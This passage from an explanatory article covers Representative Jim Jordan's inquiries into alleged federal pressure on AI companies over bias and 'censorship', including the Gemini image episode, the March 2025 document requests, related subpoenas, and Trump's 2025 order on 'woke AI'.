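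The staff made four recommendations. Officials should stay out of private companies' decisions about algorithms and training data when those decisions concern "misinformation" or "bias". The government should stop funding censorship-related research, and it should stop working with foreign bodies on AI rules that lead to censorship. Congress should avoid needless AI regulation that would give officials leverage over companies. The staff also backed two bills, neither of which became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

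### The Gemini pictures

The staff's most vivid example was Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users who asked it for historical scenes got images that included racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The staff wrote that federal engagement with the company "may have caused" the errors.

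This would require Google to have changed its approach to bias because of something officials said or did. But the staff quoted a Google employee who said external testing was the only commitment the company was not already meeting. If that is right, Google was already doing what it promised in the bias pledge. It had listed avoiding "unfair bias" among its published AI principles in 2018, when Trump was president. OpenAI announced in July 2022 that it had adjusted its image generator, DALL·E 2, to show people of more varied backgrounds, a year before any company signed the White House commitments.

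External testing could in theory have led to the same result, if outside testers had criticised Gemini's pictures as too uniform and Google had then overcorrected. No public evidence shows that this happened. The episode illustrates how a developer's tuning can distort what millions of users see, but it is very weak evidence of federal pressure.

### Is reducing bias censorship?

Greg Lukianoff, who heads the free-speech organisation FIRE, testified on the day the NSF report came out. The House Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government printed his submission in its hearing record, along with Biden's executive order, which the Republican Thomas Massie had entered. Lukianoff argued that people use AI to find things out, so limiting what a model may produce also limits what its users can learn. This argument does not depend on Gemini or on proof of coercion. He feared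 that a few people would decide, in the name of "safety", which ideas and even which questions to permit. He regarded regulatory overreach as the gravest threat the government posed in this field.

A defender of this work can reply that much of what Jordan's staff complained about has nothing to do with opinions. If a hiring system marks down applications from women, or a medical system misses disease on darker skin, correcting the error makes the system more accurate without silencing anyone. Testing whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon has even less to do with political debate. Developers also have free-speech rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as expression. A company could argue that its choices about how to train a model are expression too, but the Court has not decided that.

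These two positions conflict less than they seem to, because "bias" can mean either a measurable error in a medical system or an answer about immigration that a reviewer dislikes. An official who is allowed to press a company about one may go on to press it about the other. The White House had said that the testing pledge would also guard against AI's "broader societal effects", a phrase with no obvious limit. Lukianoff's worry is reasonable as a warning about where official involvement could lead, but showing that officials had steered a model away from lawful views would require records from the companies.

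### The letters of 13 March 2025

Jordan asked for those records on 13 March 2025 and set a deadline of 27 March. He wrote to Apple, the seven companies that had made the first pledges in July 2023, and Nvidia, IBM, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce, Cohere, Stability AI and Scale AI. In an announcement reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the committee said it was examining how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies.

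The sixteen recipients are the same sixteen companies that signed the voluntary commitments. That probably explains why Elon Musk's company xAI, which never signed, was left out. All Global News' *Jim Jordan Investigates Biden Admin's Potential AI Censorship*, retelling a TechCrunch story, suggested instead that Jordan may have omitted xAI because Musk was close to Trump. The commitments also explain why Adobe and Nvidia were included, although neither is known for running a platform for speech.

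Jordan requested communications dated from 1 January 2020, the start of the last full year of Trump's first term, to 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office. His four categories covered the companies' exchanges with the government, their internal discussions of those exchanges, and their dealings with third parties about any "suppression, restriction, or reduced circulation" of the content of an AI system or its training data, user inputs, or outputs.

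Read literally, that wording covers much more than bias. If the FBI had told OpenAI that a foreign government was using ChatGPT to write propaganda for fake accounts, and OpenAI had then blocked the operators, the company would have restricted inputs and outputs after hearing from an official. Its emails with the FBI would therefore seem to fall within the request. This is an interpretation, and Jordan may not have had such cases in mind, but he had shown interest in that kind of contact before. In April 2024, he asked Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and the FBI for records of their recent dealings, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Demands Documents of Renewed Big Tech and FBI Outreach* (2024).

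The letters were requests, though some of the press called them subpoenas, including Engadget in *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. A company that ignores a request risks, at first, only a subpoena. If it then ignores the subpoena, it risks being held in contempt of Congress. The committee had needed subpoenas to get Meta's internal emails.

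Nvidia, Microsoft and Stability AI declined to comment when TechCrunch asked about the letters, and most of the others did not reply immediately. More than twenty months later, no company's answer to Jordan is public. The committee has published no finding from the letters and no document that a company supplied in response. Some of the sixteen companies may have cooperated privately, but as of December 2026 the inquiry has added nothing to the public evidence that the staff had two years earlier.

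### The foreign-censorship subpoenas

Jordan has obtained a great deal from technology companies in a separate inquiry that is easily confused with this one. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025) announced that on 25 February 2025 he subpoenaed Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X Corp. He wanted their communications with foreign governments about complying with foreign speech laws and orders. The two inquiries overlap a little, because he also wanted to know whether the Biden administration had "aided or abetted" those governments.

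AI companies entered this inquiry later. On 16 March 2026 Jordan wrote to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, to remind them that the subpoenas were still in force and covered new messages. He was reacting to reports that European Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, had moved to an encrypted app and set their messages to delete automatically. The House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026) reported that companies had produced thousands of documents. Those documents concern the Commission and European governments, and are not evidence that the Biden White House influenced ChatGPT or Gemini.

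### Trump's own demands on AI

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma that developers should keep out. Trump cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and Founding Fathers in pictures, apparently a reference to Gemini. Contracts were to require suppliers to pay for removing their models if the government cancelled over a breach.

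The order applies only to models the government buys, and it states that officials should be hesitant to regulate models sold to the public. A government has more freedom to choose its own software than to tell a company what to offer everyone else. But developers often build many products on one model, and a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to change that model for all its customers. Because the order put money at stake over the viewpoint of a model's answers, while Biden's voluntary commitments carried no stated penalty, anyone who thinks the commitments were coercive ought to be at least as troubled by the order.

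The federal government also kept testing AI models. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The centre kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies described its security tests of their systems that September. It also examined models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and reported that they echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. A federal agency was therefore grading AI models on the political content of their answers, which is close to what Jordan's staff had feared from its predecessor, although publishing such a score threatens nobody. The period covered by Jordan's letters ends on the day Trump took office, so they could not uncover any of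 this.

Jordan has little time left to press the sixteen companies. Democrats won both chambers in the 2026 midterm elections and will take over the House and its subpoena power on 3 January 2027. House subpoenas lapse when the Congress ends, so the foreign-censorship subpoenas will expire that day unless the new majority renews them. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is tracking what Democrats say they will investigate instead. Nvidia, which received Jordan's letter, is already a target over its compliance with export controls and its dealings with the Trump administration.
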